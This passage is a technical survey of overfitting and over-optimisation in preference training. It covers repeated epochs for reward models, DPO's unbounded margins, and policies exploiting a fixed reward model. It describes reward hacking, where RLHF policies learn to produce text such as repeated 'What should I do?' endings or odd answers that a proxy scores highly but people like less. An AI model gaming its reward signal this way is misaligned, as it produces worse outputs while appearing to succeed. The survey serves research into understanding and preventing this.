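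Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice science questions and saw the training loss fall in steps. It dropped from 0.8 to 0.5 at the end of the first epoch and from 0.5 to below 0.2 at the end of the second, with little change in between. They first suspected a bug, but other developers had seen the same curves with different training code.

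To test whether memory was the cause, they trained for two epochs without reshuffling the questions. In each epoch the learning rate rose over the first tenth of the batches and then declined towards zero. If the steps came from memory, the model should remember only the questions it had trained on at a high learning rate. As predicted, training loss in the second epoch stayed level at first, fell sharply when training reached questions from the high-rate period, and rose again near the end, on questions from the low-rate period. Validation loss got worse during the sharp fall and recovered afterwards. In a further run over three epochs, validation loss jumped in the third epoch while accuracy on new questions continued to improve, the same pattern as in the table of margins.

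*Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (Orhan, 2023) measured this kind of memory directly in 19 models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on 600 sentences from blog posts newer than its pretraining data. The test then paired a studied sentence with a new one, and a model succeeded if its loss was lower on the studied sentence. After one exposure, almost all the models scored very highly, even when the new sentence was a copy with a single word swapped, such as "duty" for "obligation". Completing a studied sentence from its first half was much harder, and most models needed three exposures to do it nearly perfectly.

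A reward model needs only recognition, because it outputs a single number. Recognition also held up much better than sentence completion, which fell steeply within ten updates when Orhan continued training a 6-billion-parameter model on news articles. These figures are probably close to an upper limit, since Orhan chose the learning rates and batch sizes that gave the best memory.

Reward models can show the same stepwise drops in training loss. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 1-billion-parameter reward models on two collections of human preferences, PRISM (57,900 comparisons) and Community Alignment (137,000). On PRISM, the training loss dropped sharply at each epoch boundary. Held-out loss and accuracy were best after one epoch. By the end of the third, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment.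 They used LoRA at rank 32, so tuning only a small share of the weights does not reliably prevent overfitting.

Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on each collection, leaving each comparison out of the training data for five of them. They measured memorisation of a comparison as the average probability that models trained on it gave to the recorded choice, minus the average for models not trained on it. Memorisation was highest where the user had strongly preferred one response. If reward models mainly memorised contentious labels, it should have been highest where people were nearly indifferent. On PRISM, the training loss partly explains the pattern because it required wider margins for stronger preferences, but the pattern also appeared on Community Alignment, where the loss had no such requirement.

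The models also memorised the cases in which users chose a short answer or a refusal, because the models tended to favour long answers and answers that complied with the request. These cases look more like the bandit's single comparison than like random error. Their labels may be correct, but there are too few similar examples for the model to learn when users prefer a short answer or a refusal.

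### A similar failure in click prediction

Recommendation systems have a more dramatic version of the problem, which Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2022) named the one-epoch phenomenon in *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models*. At the online retailer Alibaba, models that predict whether a user will click on an advertisement improved throughout the first epoch and got abruptly worse at the start of the second. Image classifiers, by contrast, usually train for hundreds of epochs and overfit gradually.

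A click model stores a short list of numbers, called an embedding, for every user, product and category, and a shared network combines these embeddings into a prediction. Most products appear rarely in the data. Alibaba's sample had 10 million examples and 22 million distinct IDs, and the less common half of the IDs made up 2.5% of occurrences. When Zhang and colleagues removed the product IDs, the sudden drop disappeared, but the model became less accurate overall. Dropout and weight decay, two standard defences against overfitting, made no difference. Freezing the shared network after the first epoch reduced the drop, but freezing the embeddings instead did not.

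Lettich and Gupta, at Meta, explain this with a small model that they can solve exactly. Suppose a product's stored value is the average of the N labels it has received. Its true value varies between products with variance τ², and each label adds noise with variance ν². The shared network multiplies the stored value by a weight w. For a new example, the best weight is

w = τ² / (τ² + ν²/N)

If τ² and ν² are equal, the best weight for a new example is 0.5 when the product has been seen once and 0.99 when it has been seen 99 times, so the network should give less weight to the embeddings of rare products. For an example it has already trained on, the best weight is always 1, because the stored average includes the label to be predicted. The second epoch therefore trains the network to rely too heavily on the embeddings of rare products, which are the least reliable.

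Lettich and Gupta then produced the failure without a second epoch. For each batch, they updated the embeddings, scored the same examples again, and then updated the shared network. After one epoch, validation loss was 1.9%, 2.9% and 13.1% worse than with ordinary training on three datasets. With the order reversed, it stayed within 0.5% of ordinary training. Leaking a label into its own input is therefore enough to cause harm, although they say they have not measured how much of the usual second-epoch drop comes from this leakage.

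Remedies that target the embeddings can make further epochs useful. *Multi-Epoch Learning for Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) erased all the embeddings at the start of each epoch and kept the shared network. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a clicked example scores higher than an unclicked one. On data from the shopping site Taobao, a basic network reached an AUC of 0.871 after one ordinary epoch and 0.903 after two with the reset. The method was less dependable in Lettich and Gupta's tests. On film ratings, it raised AUC from 0.677 to 0.680 after two epochs, but AUC fell to 0.671 by the fourth.

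Lettich and Gupta instead penalise the shared network for relying on poorly supported embeddings. On Amazon electronics reviews, AUC rose from 0.852 after one epoch to 0.875 after four, compared with 0.823 for plain repetition. Penalising reliance on all embeddings equally reached only 0.852, which is good evidence that rare items cause the problem. Li and Lyu (2025), in *Adaptive Regularization for Large-Scale Sparse Feature Embedding Models*, attribute the problem to embeddings growing too large, and limit their size. But under Lettich and Gupta's penalty the embeddings grew freely while validation loss improved, so growth by itself does not seem to be the cause.

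This explanation doesn't apply unchanged to reward models, because they have no separate entry for each comparison or user. They store embeddings for tokens, which recur often and have already been shaped by pretraining. Something similar could still happen if the first epoch leaves a trace of each comparison in the lower layers and the later layers learn to rely on it in the second. Orhan's experiments show that the trace exists, but not that later layers come to depend on it. Such reliance would explain why reward models overfit faster than the bandit. Zhang and colleagues found that in click prediction, logistic regression, which like the bandit has no shared network on top, overfits slightly but without the sudden drop.

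### Telling noise, rarity and memory apart

Memorisation is the best documented of these causes, and the only one that explains why the overfitting starts in the second epoch. It isn't harmful on its own. InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning overfitted on validation loss after one epoch, yet further epochs improved both its reward-model scores and human ratings. Noise explains why a reward model that has memorised its labels becomes overconfident, and there is little doubt from the arithmetic that this happens, but it explains the fall in accuracy less well. Rare comparisons could explain that fall, since a memorised exception can distort the scores of other responses, but the evidence for this in reward models is a correlation and an analogy.

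Dividing all the scores by one constant after the second epoch would distinguish overconfidence from worse ranking. The constant is chosen to minimise the loss on a separate set of comparisons, which takes little compute. In the label-noise example, dividing a margin of 5 by 5.1 brings it back to 0.97 and undoes all the damage. If the held-out loss stays high after this correction, the model has learned something false about which responses are better. Rescaling could not repair the drop of two to three points in accuracy that Verhoeven and colleagues found.

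Zhu and colleagues' setup would allow sharper tests, because their 6-billion-parameter model supplies the true probability behind every label. Training on those probabilities instead of randomly drawn labels would remove the noise and change nothing else. If the second epoch still raised the held-out loss, noise could not be the whole cause. Another run could redraw the label for each comparison in every epoch while keeping the text the same. If that made the second epoch harmless, the harm would come from memorizing labels rather than from repeating text.

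To test whether rarity matters, researchers could sort the held-out comparisons by how many similar ones the training set contains. If reward models fail as the bandit does, the loss should rise mostly on comparisons with few similar ones, whereas uniform label noise should raise it everywhere. Researchers could also adapt Lettich and Gupta's experiment with the order of updates by updating a reward model's lower layers on a batch, scoring the batch again, and then updating the upper layers, all within the first epoch. If held-out loss rose as it did in the click models, the two failures would probably have the same cause.

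## Overfitting in direct preference optimisation

DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, so the policy can overfit to them. A second epoch repeats the same labels. Some developers got their best model after three epochs, while others saw responses get worse before the first epoch was half over. The form of the loss explains part of this difference.

### From the best policy to a loss

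DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under RLHF's objective. Solved for the score, the formula becomes

r(x, y) = β log(policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for any two responses to one prompt, so it drops out when the score of the rejected response b is subtracted from the score of the preferred response a:

r(x, a) − r(x, b) = βh

h = log(policy(a | x) / reference(a | x)) − log(policy(b | x) / reference(b | x))

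The Bradley-Terry loss needs only this difference, so the DPO loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ(βh)

The quantity β log(policy/reference) does the job of a reward model's score, and researchers call it the implicit reward. The margin is βh.

In the example of the two beach post summaries, a reference model might write A 20% of the time and B 80%. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so h is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training then moves the policy to 40% and 60%, A's probability has doubled and B's has fallen by a quarter, so h = log 2 − log 0.75 = 0.98. With β = 1, the margin is 0.98 and the loss is 0.32. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.098 and the loss is still 0.65.

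The policy can have a positive margin and still prefer B. At 40% it still writes B more often, but DPO counts the comparison as correct because the policy has moved towards A relative to the reference model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, prove that when the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough, a policy can keep lowering the DPO loss while still preferring that response. They treat this as a flaw in DPO, but in the beach example, if A scores one point higher and β is 1, the best policy under RLHF's own objective also writes A only 40% of the time. DPO accuracy is the share of comparisons with a positive margin. It measures how the policy has moved, so even 100% accuracy is weak evidence of what the policy writes.

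### A margin without a limit

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar and colleagues (2023) considered two responses, A and B, where every label favours A. The Bradley-Terry model gives A a 100% chance of winning only if its score is infinitely higher than B's. Dividing that difference by β, the strength of the KL penalty, leaves it infinite, so the best policy never writes B, however strong the penalty is.

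People seldom agree unanimously, but most training comparisons have only one label, so the data look unanimous, as they did for the three-armed bandit's single comparison of arms 1 and 3. RLHF has some protection against this because developers usually stop training the reward model while its margins are finite, and β then limits how far the policy follows them. In DPO, the margin is made up of the policy's own log-ratios, so widening it changes the policy directly. Yang and colleagues report that Fisch and colleagues (2024) showed that DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinity, often leaving even preferred responses with almost no probability.

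Azar and colleagues' remedy, called IPO, replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared distance from a target. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, write it in a form that makes the comparison with DPO easy:

IPO loss = (βh − 1)²

The loss is lowest at a margin of 1 and rises again at wider margins. They also test a third loss, SLiC, which is max(0, 1 − βh). It is zero at margins of 1 or more, so a comparison beyond that point no longer changes the policy.

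If the data held many labels for one comparison, the three losses would settle at these margins:

| Share of labels favouring A | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | Anywhere from −1 to 1 |
| 73% | 0.99 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 100% | No limit | 1 | 1 or more |

As the labels approach unanimity, DPO's margin grows without limit, while IPO's stays bounded. IPO's target limits βh, where h is the policy's movement, so β again controls how far the policy moves. A small β still permits enormous changes, however. With β = 0.5, the target is h = 2, which multiplies the odds of A over B by 7.4. With β = 0.1, it is h = 10, which multiplies them by about 22,000.

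### Decline within the first epoch

Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters from the open Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts. They first gave each model supervised fine-tuning on the same task, then trained it for one epoch on 92,000 comparisons of summaries. They did this with each of the three losses at seven values of β, for a total of 63 runs across the three model sizes. GPT-4 judged each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts against the summaries in the dataset, with each pair shown in random order. The team also tested four intermediate checkpoints from each run.

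As the policy's KL divergence from the reference model grew, its win rate first rose and then fell. Most runs of the 6.9-billion-parameter models with weak KL control reached their best win rate in the first 25% of the epoch. After that, the policy kept moving away from the reference model while its summaries got worse.

An epoch here was about 720 updates, so a quarter of it was about 180. The learning rate reached its full value over the first 150 updates, so many of these policies were past their best soon afterwards. The exact position of each peak is uncertain because there were so few checkpoints, and a single win rate measured on 256 posts has a standard error of about three points. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single result because it recurred across losses and model sizes. It also appeared when the team trained Google's Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's helpfulness and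 harmlessness comparisons with DPO and SLiC.

This decline is mostly over-optimisation. In the first quarter of an epoch the policy has not seen any comparison twice, so memorised labels can't be lowering its loss. At most, some overfitting could come from posts or summaries that recur in several comparisons, as it did with InstructGPT's shuffled rankings. A second epoch would add the usual problem of repeated labels when the policy may already be declining.

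The loss and the size of the model both affected how soon the decline began. DPO and SLiC behaved alike, but IPO moved the policy less for the same β, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The 1-billion-parameter model did badly under all three losses. It drifted much further than the larger models at the same settings and began to over-optimise almost immediately.

Response length explains only part of this. Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone predicted a response's implicit reward better in smaller models than in larger ones. They suggest that a model with little capacity relies on simple features. But when they trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length penalty, the hump remained and may have become steeper.

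The implicit reward's accuracy had almost no relation to the win rate under DPO or SLiC. Under IPO the two rose together, but only because larger models did better on both, and the relation disappeared within each model size. The training objective predicted the win rate no better, so DPO loss is a doubtful signal for when to stop training. The win rates fitted the curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used to describe over-optimisation in ordinary RLHF, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well.

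### What the loss leaves undetermined

The usual explanation for over-optimisation in RLHF is that the policy writes unfamiliar responses and the reward model scores some of them too highly. DPO never samples a response during training, so Rafailov and colleagues propose instead that it over-optimises because the preference comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined.

For each possible response y, let w(y) = log policy(y) − log reference(y). A comparison of a with b affects the loss only through h = w(a) − w(b). The comparisons can be written as a matrix with one row per comparison and one column per possible response. Each row has +1 in the column for a, −1 in the column for b and 0 everywhere else, so multiplying the matrix by the vector of all w values gives h for every comparison. Because there are vastly more possible responses than comparisons, many changes to w leave every h,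 and therefore the loss, unchanged. These changes form the matrix's null space.

Their example has one prompt and three possible responses. The data contains two comparisons of y₁ and y₂ with opposite labels, and no comparisons involving y₃. If the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy does too. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) gives them equal probability and has a loss of 0.69 on each comparison. The policy (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) has the same loss, and so, in the limit, does (0, 0, 1), which always produces y₃.

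The DPO loss does not determine how much probability the policy gives to responses outside the comparisons. Contradictory labels make this easier to show because they give the loss a minimum at a finite margin, but it is also true with one ordinary comparison between A and B. A policy that writes A 40% of the time, B 20% and other responses 40% has the same loss as one that writes A 4%, B 2% and other responses 94%, because the ratio of A to B is unchanged. Switching to IPO or SLiC doesn't help, since both depend on the same difference in log-ratios, h. The KL penalty in RLHF applies to whatever the policy writes, but in DPO it remains only as the log-ratios of the two responses in each comparison.

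The argument establishes which solutions the loss permits, but the one training reaches depends on the network, which starts at the reference model and uses the same weights for every response. Rafailov and colleagues therefore trained a small recurrent network on a toy task, a tree with three choices at each step. They fine-tuned it on three paths through the tree, then trained it on a single comparison between two of them. Under all three losses, the compared paths lost probability during training, and a few paths absent from the data gained a lot of it. DPO's results varied considerably between repeated runs, as one would expect if many solutions have the same loss. A language model trained on 92,000 comparisons is much more constrained than a network trained on one, so the toy task shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it does.

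They offer another interpretation of β's role. A language model's output for each next token can serve as an estimate of how good the rest of the response will be. The estimate at one token then depends on the estimates for all the tokens that could follow it, including ones the data never covers. With a small β, the largest of these estimates dominates. Suppose three next tokens are equally good but the model overestimates one by 0.5. With β = 1, that token receives 45% of the weight, and with β = 0.1 it receives 99%. This would explain why a policy with a small β goes wrong even when it fits the comparisons well, but they did not test this interpretation separately.

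### When preferred responses become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred response as well as that of the rejected one, even though training is meant to make preferred responses more likely. The loss can still fall when this happens, as long as the probability of the rejected response falls by a larger factor.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that some decline in the log-probability of preferred responses is to be expected. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO begins, so those responses resemble samples from the reference model. The average of log(policy/reference) over samples from the reference model is the negative of the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, so it is zero if the policy still matches the reference model and negative otherwise.

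Suppose the reference model gives each of two good summaries a probability of 50%, and both appear equally often as preferred responses. If the policy moves to 80% and 20%, the log-ratio rises by 0.47 on the first and falls by 0.92 on the second. The average change is −0.22, even though the policy may have improved by favouring the better summary. The average would also fall if the policy favoured the worse one. A negative average is therefore evidence that the policy has moved, but not that it has become better or worse.

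In their experiments, win rate rose at first as the preferred responses became less likely, then fell once the decline had gone far enough. The probability lost by the recorded responses must go to other responses, and early in training it apparently went to better summaries. The argument is weaker when the comparisons contain other models' responses that the reference model never trained on. Those responses are not samples from the reference model, so their average log-ratio could rise, and a steady fall would be harder to dismiss.

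### Runs that gained from more epochs

The best-known case of a policy improving after the first epoch is Zephyr, Hugging Face's 7-billion-parameter chat model. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (*Zephyr*, 2023) fine-tuned the open model Mistral 7B for one epoch on about 200,000 dialogues. They then ran DPO with β = 0.1 on UltraFeedback, a collection of 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from different models that GPT-4 had rated. They used the highest-rated response as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.

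After one epoch of DPO, the model's accuracy on the training comparisons was perfect. The team took this as a sign of strong overfitting, and was surprised that the responses kept getting better:

| Training | MT-Bench score out of 10 | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| One epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| Three epochs of DPO (released model) | 7.34 | 90.6% |

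In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores answers to two-turn conversations, and in AlpacaEval it compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Perfect training accuracy proves that the policy had fitted its labels, but overfitting also requires held-out results to get worse, and on these benchmarks they improved. However, when Tunstall and colleagues ran the preceding supervised fine-tuning for more than one epoch, longer DPO training made the model worse.

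Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, found smaller gains on a narrower task, training a chatbot to avoid any topic its instructions forbid, such as American universities for a service that advises on British ones. They generated 162,000 conversations in which the chatbot's last reply mentions the forbidden topic, and had a language model rewrite that reply without it. They used the rewrite as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one. With β = 0.5, a 7-billion-parameter model avoided the topic in 65.6% of validation cases before DPO, and in 80.2%, 81.2% and 82.8% after one, two and three epochs.

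The validation topics did not appear in training, so the model was not recalling particular conversations. If the team used the whole validation split of about 3,200 conversations, each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The 2.6-point gain from the first epoch to the third is then probably real, but the one-point gain in the second could be chance. Castricato and colleagues suggest that the high β may have kept the later gains small, but they did not try a lower one. They trained their final models for one epoch because they wanted to change the chatbot's other behaviour as little as possible. The validation score would not have detected any damage to its other answers.

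Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, also trained for several epochs, but each epoch used new comparisons. Their method, PlurPO, trains chat models not to side automatically with users who describe a personal conflict. In each epoch, the current model writes new responses, and a frozen copy of the original model simulates the other people involved, who accept or veto each one. Responses that everyone accepts become the preferred ones, and the current model then trains on the resulting comparisons. Success over several such epochs is therefore no evidence that repeating a fixed set of comparisons is safe.

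PlurPO also adds a term to the DPO loss that rewards a high probability for the preferred response. This removes some of the freedom described in the null-space argument, because lowering the probability of both responses together now increases the loss. This version did better than plain DPO in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' tests. But training also led some models to answer as if they were one of the people in the conflict, describing their own hurt feelings, and the team ran an additional epoch with different comparisons to correct this.

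### Runs in which held-out results got worse

In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) present a method that learns how strong each preference is from labels that compare one preference with another. The method takes twice as many updates as one epoch of DPO, so for a fair test they also trained four versions of DPO for two epochs. They trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on UltraFeedback with a β of 0.1, the same dataset and β that Zephyr's developers had used.

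| Version of DPO | Held-out accuracy after 1 and 2 epochs | RewardBench score after 1 and 2 epochs | Win rate after 1 and 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.2%, 68.4% | 75.5, 73.3 | Baseline |
| Fixed required margin | 71.2%, 68.7% | 75.8, 73.5 | 54.9%, 57.6% |
| Required margin set by rating gap | 71.9%, 69.7% | 77.5, 75.8 | 61.3%, 56.1% |
| Loss weighted by rating gap | 72.1%, 70.0% | 77.1, 75.2 | 53.7%, 59.5% |

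Held-out accuracy fell by two to three points in every version. This is overfitting in the strict sense, and the fall is about as large as the one Verhoeven and colleagues found over three epochs in separate reward models. But win rates against standard DPO, as judged by a larger reward model, rose in two versions and fell in the third, so the responses did not get consistently worse. The best two-epoch version won 59.5% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the best one-epoch version.

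The win rates need some caution because the judge was also trained on UltraFeedback, so it shares whatever biases that dataset has. Chittepu and colleagues also don't specify whether they compared the two-epoch models with standard DPO after one epoch or after two. If it was two, a rise in win rate could simply mean that standard DPO had deteriorated faster.

In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran DPO for much longer, on a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. They used human preferences from the HelpSteer2 dataset and randomly flipped 20% of the training labels but none of the test labels. Between the fourth and eighth epochs, the training loss fell from 0.328 to 0.114. The test loss rose from 0.682 to 0.734 and test accuracy fell from 57.1% to 54.1%, averaged over eight runs.

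A test loss of 0.734 is worse than the 0.693 of a model that gives both responses in every pair an equal chance of being preferred. With a fifth of the training labels flipped at random, a model that predicted every original label but couldn't identify the flipped ones could get its average training loss no lower than about 0.50. The policy's training loss was already down to 0.328 by the fourth epoch, so it must have memorised many of the flipped labels by then. Liu and colleagues give no figures for the first two epochs, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the second epoch did harm.

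They ran their own method on the same schedule. It treats each label as uncertain. At the settings they used, the loss for a comparison with a clear winner is lowest when the policy gives that winner an 80% chance, a margin of 1.4. From the fourth epoch to the eighth, test loss stayed at 0.679 and accuracy stayed near 57.4%. This supports Azar and colleagues' diagnosis that unlimited margins cause much of the damage, although the method also used some of the labels differently from plain DPO.

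### Why the results disagree

| Study | Model | β | Source of labels | Measured | With longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Pythia, 1B to 6.9B | Seven values | People | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | Often worse after a quarter of an epoch |
| Tunstall and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 0.1 | GPT-4 ratings | Benchmarks judged by GPT-4 | Best after three epochs |
| Castricato and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 0.5 | Rewritten replies | Avoiding a topic | Small gains over three epochs |
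| Chittepu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1 | Language models' ratings | Held-out accuracy and win rate | Accuracy lower after two epochs, win rates mixed |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | People, 20% flipped | Held-out loss and accuracy | Worse from the fourth epoch to the eighth |

The choice of measure explains some of the disagreement, because Chittepu and colleagues saw accuracy fall while win rates rose in the same models. Accuracy measures how well the policy ranks two responses that other models wrote, while win rate measures how good its own responses are. Zephyr was trained on the same collection with the same β, so it too may have become worse at ranking held-out responses while its own answers improved, though this is an inference from a different and smaller model.

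The contrast between Zephyr and the Pythia models is harder to explain, since GPT-4 judged generated responses in both cases. A lower learning rate can't be the reason, because both teams used a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Zephyr's three epochs also came to about 6,000 updates, eight times as many as one epoch for Pythia. Weak KL control made the decline come earlier in the Pythia runs, but Zephyr's β of 0.1 is a common setting rather than a strict one.

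The data is a more likely reason, though nobody has tested it directly. The Pythia models had already trained for an epoch on summarising Reddit posts, and their preference data covered only that task. UltraFeedback covers many kinds of request and includes responses from stronger models, so Zephyr had more to gain from further training. GPT-4 also both labelled UltraFeedback and judged Zephyr's answers, so training further on its labels would raise Zephyr's scores even if people saw no improvement. GPT-4 judged the Pythia models too, but they had trained on human labels. Asking people to compare Zephyr's answers after one epoch and after three would show how much of the gain came only from matching GPT-4's preferences.

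Label noise probably explains why the HelpSteer2 model deteriorated and the topic-avoidance model did not. Castricato and colleagues filtered their data so that the preferred reply avoided the topic and the rejected one mentioned it. Rechecking such labels would give the same result, so a wide margin is justified. With a fifth of the labels flipped, a wide margin is wrong on many comparisons. But the two models also differ in size by a factor of 14, and in the Pythia experiments, which varied size on the same data, the smallest model deteriorated soonest.

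## Too much optimisation against a fixed reward model

In RLHF, unlike in DPO, the policy generates new responses throughout training, but training can still go wrong because the reward model that scores them stays fixed.

### How new responses find old errors

Suppose a reward model scores summaries correctly except those that end with "What should I do?" repeated three times. The supervised model writes one of these in every 1,000 summaries, and the reward model scores them three points above the rest, although they are worse. Only about one held-out comparison in 500 includes such a summary, so the error barely affects accuracy and loss.

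Optimisation can make the odd summaries common. According to the formula for RLHF's optimal policy, their share of the output rises from 0.1% to 2% with a KL penalty of strength 1, and to 96% with a penalty of strength 0.3.

PPO over-optimises against a fixed reward model gradually. A few odd summaries turn up in a batch and score highly, so the update makes them more likely. The next batch contains more of them, along with more extreme versions that the supervised model would almost never have produced, such as a summary that consists only of the question. The reward model was not trained on comparisons of such text, so its scores for it are unreliable. A score that is too low does little harm because the policy then produces less of that text, but a score that is too high leads the policy to produce more. Nothing corrects that score, because nobody labels the new text.

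*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as distribution shift: the reward model is trained on the supervised model's responses but has to score those of a policy that keeps moving away from that model. Its experiments support this explanation, since periodically retraining the reward model, with the comparisons reweighted to match the current policy's responses, significantly improved both summaries and chatbot answers. The shift is also hard to notice, because developers usually have no labelled comparisons for the kinds of responses the policy is moving towards (*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023).

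### Summaries that people liked less

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an early demonstration in Atari games, where the true score is known. Researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's reward-model score rose while its game score fell sharply.

Stiennon and colleagues found the same pattern with human judges. They trained a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters on about 47,000 comparisons, then tuned several policies against it with different KL penalties. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the ones the posters had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the higher the reward model scored a policy, the less labellers liked it.

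One of these policies had a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised model. Its summaries were long, poor and highly idiosyncratic, though they still gave the rough gist of the post. The reward model's training data included some summaries from optimised policies, but none from a policy with a KL divergence above 3.2. The team's final 1.3-billion-parameter policy, tuned against a later reward model, had a KL divergence of 18, and people preferred its summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time.

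The team also tested its reward models on altered summaries and found errors that a policy could exploit. One test used summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters don't ask for advice. Adding "What should I do?" to the end of a summary raised the smaller reward model's score about 66% of the time, compared with about 26% for the larger model, which has 6.7 billion parameters.

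The larger reward model could still predict labellers' preferences after moderate optimisation against it. Its predictions matched their choices on 69.7% of pairs of summaries from the supervised model and 62.3% of pairs from the tuned policy. Labellers' agreement with one another also fell, from 71% to about 60%, so the reward model's accuracy probably dropped mostly because the comparisons were harder to judge.

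### Replacing the judges with a gold reward model

Collecting enough human labels to measure how quality changes throughout optimisation is too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced human judgement with a stronger "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons.

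They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using both PPO without a KL penalty and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n requires no training, and its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold model scored the results but was not used in the optimisation.

For both methods, the average gold score rose and then fell as the proxy score kept climbing. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" According to a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of ten responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and got a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge answer's, so gold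 scores can be wrong too.

Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the average gain in gold score. Two formulas fitted their measurements well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. This β is different from the β in earlier formulas, which is the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, α measures how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors come to outweigh that benefit.

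The peak is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = βd

For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. At n = 60,000, the KL divergence is 10 and the gain falls to 1.16. Under the formula, the gain reaches zero at a KL divergence of 25, which would take about 200 billion responses. Best-of-n is therefore fairly safe in practice, because over-optimising badly takes so much computation.

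Nothing similar slows reinforcement learning, since each update starts from the policy the last one produced. It also uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

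### How model size and data move the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for proxies of every size, while β fell steadily as they grew. A small change in β has a large effect because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 41 and raises the gain at that point from 1.8 to 2.2.

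The size of the policy mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's. Rafailov and colleagues found that small models over-optimise sooner in DPO, which is consistent with this result because the policy in DPO also serves as the reward model.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, although α and β didn't follow a neat trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. To check whether these proxies simply needed more updates, Gao and colleagues trained some on 2,000 comparisons for four epochs:

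| Training data | Epochs | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons | 4 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.655 |

The extra epochs neither raised nor lowered the gold score, while four times as many different comparisons raised it substantially. This is weak evidence about human labels, however, because the gold model's labels contain no random disagreement. The proxies had also learned very little, since their loss was close to 0.693, the value for guessing.

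Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the effect of data on current models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies for one epoch on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

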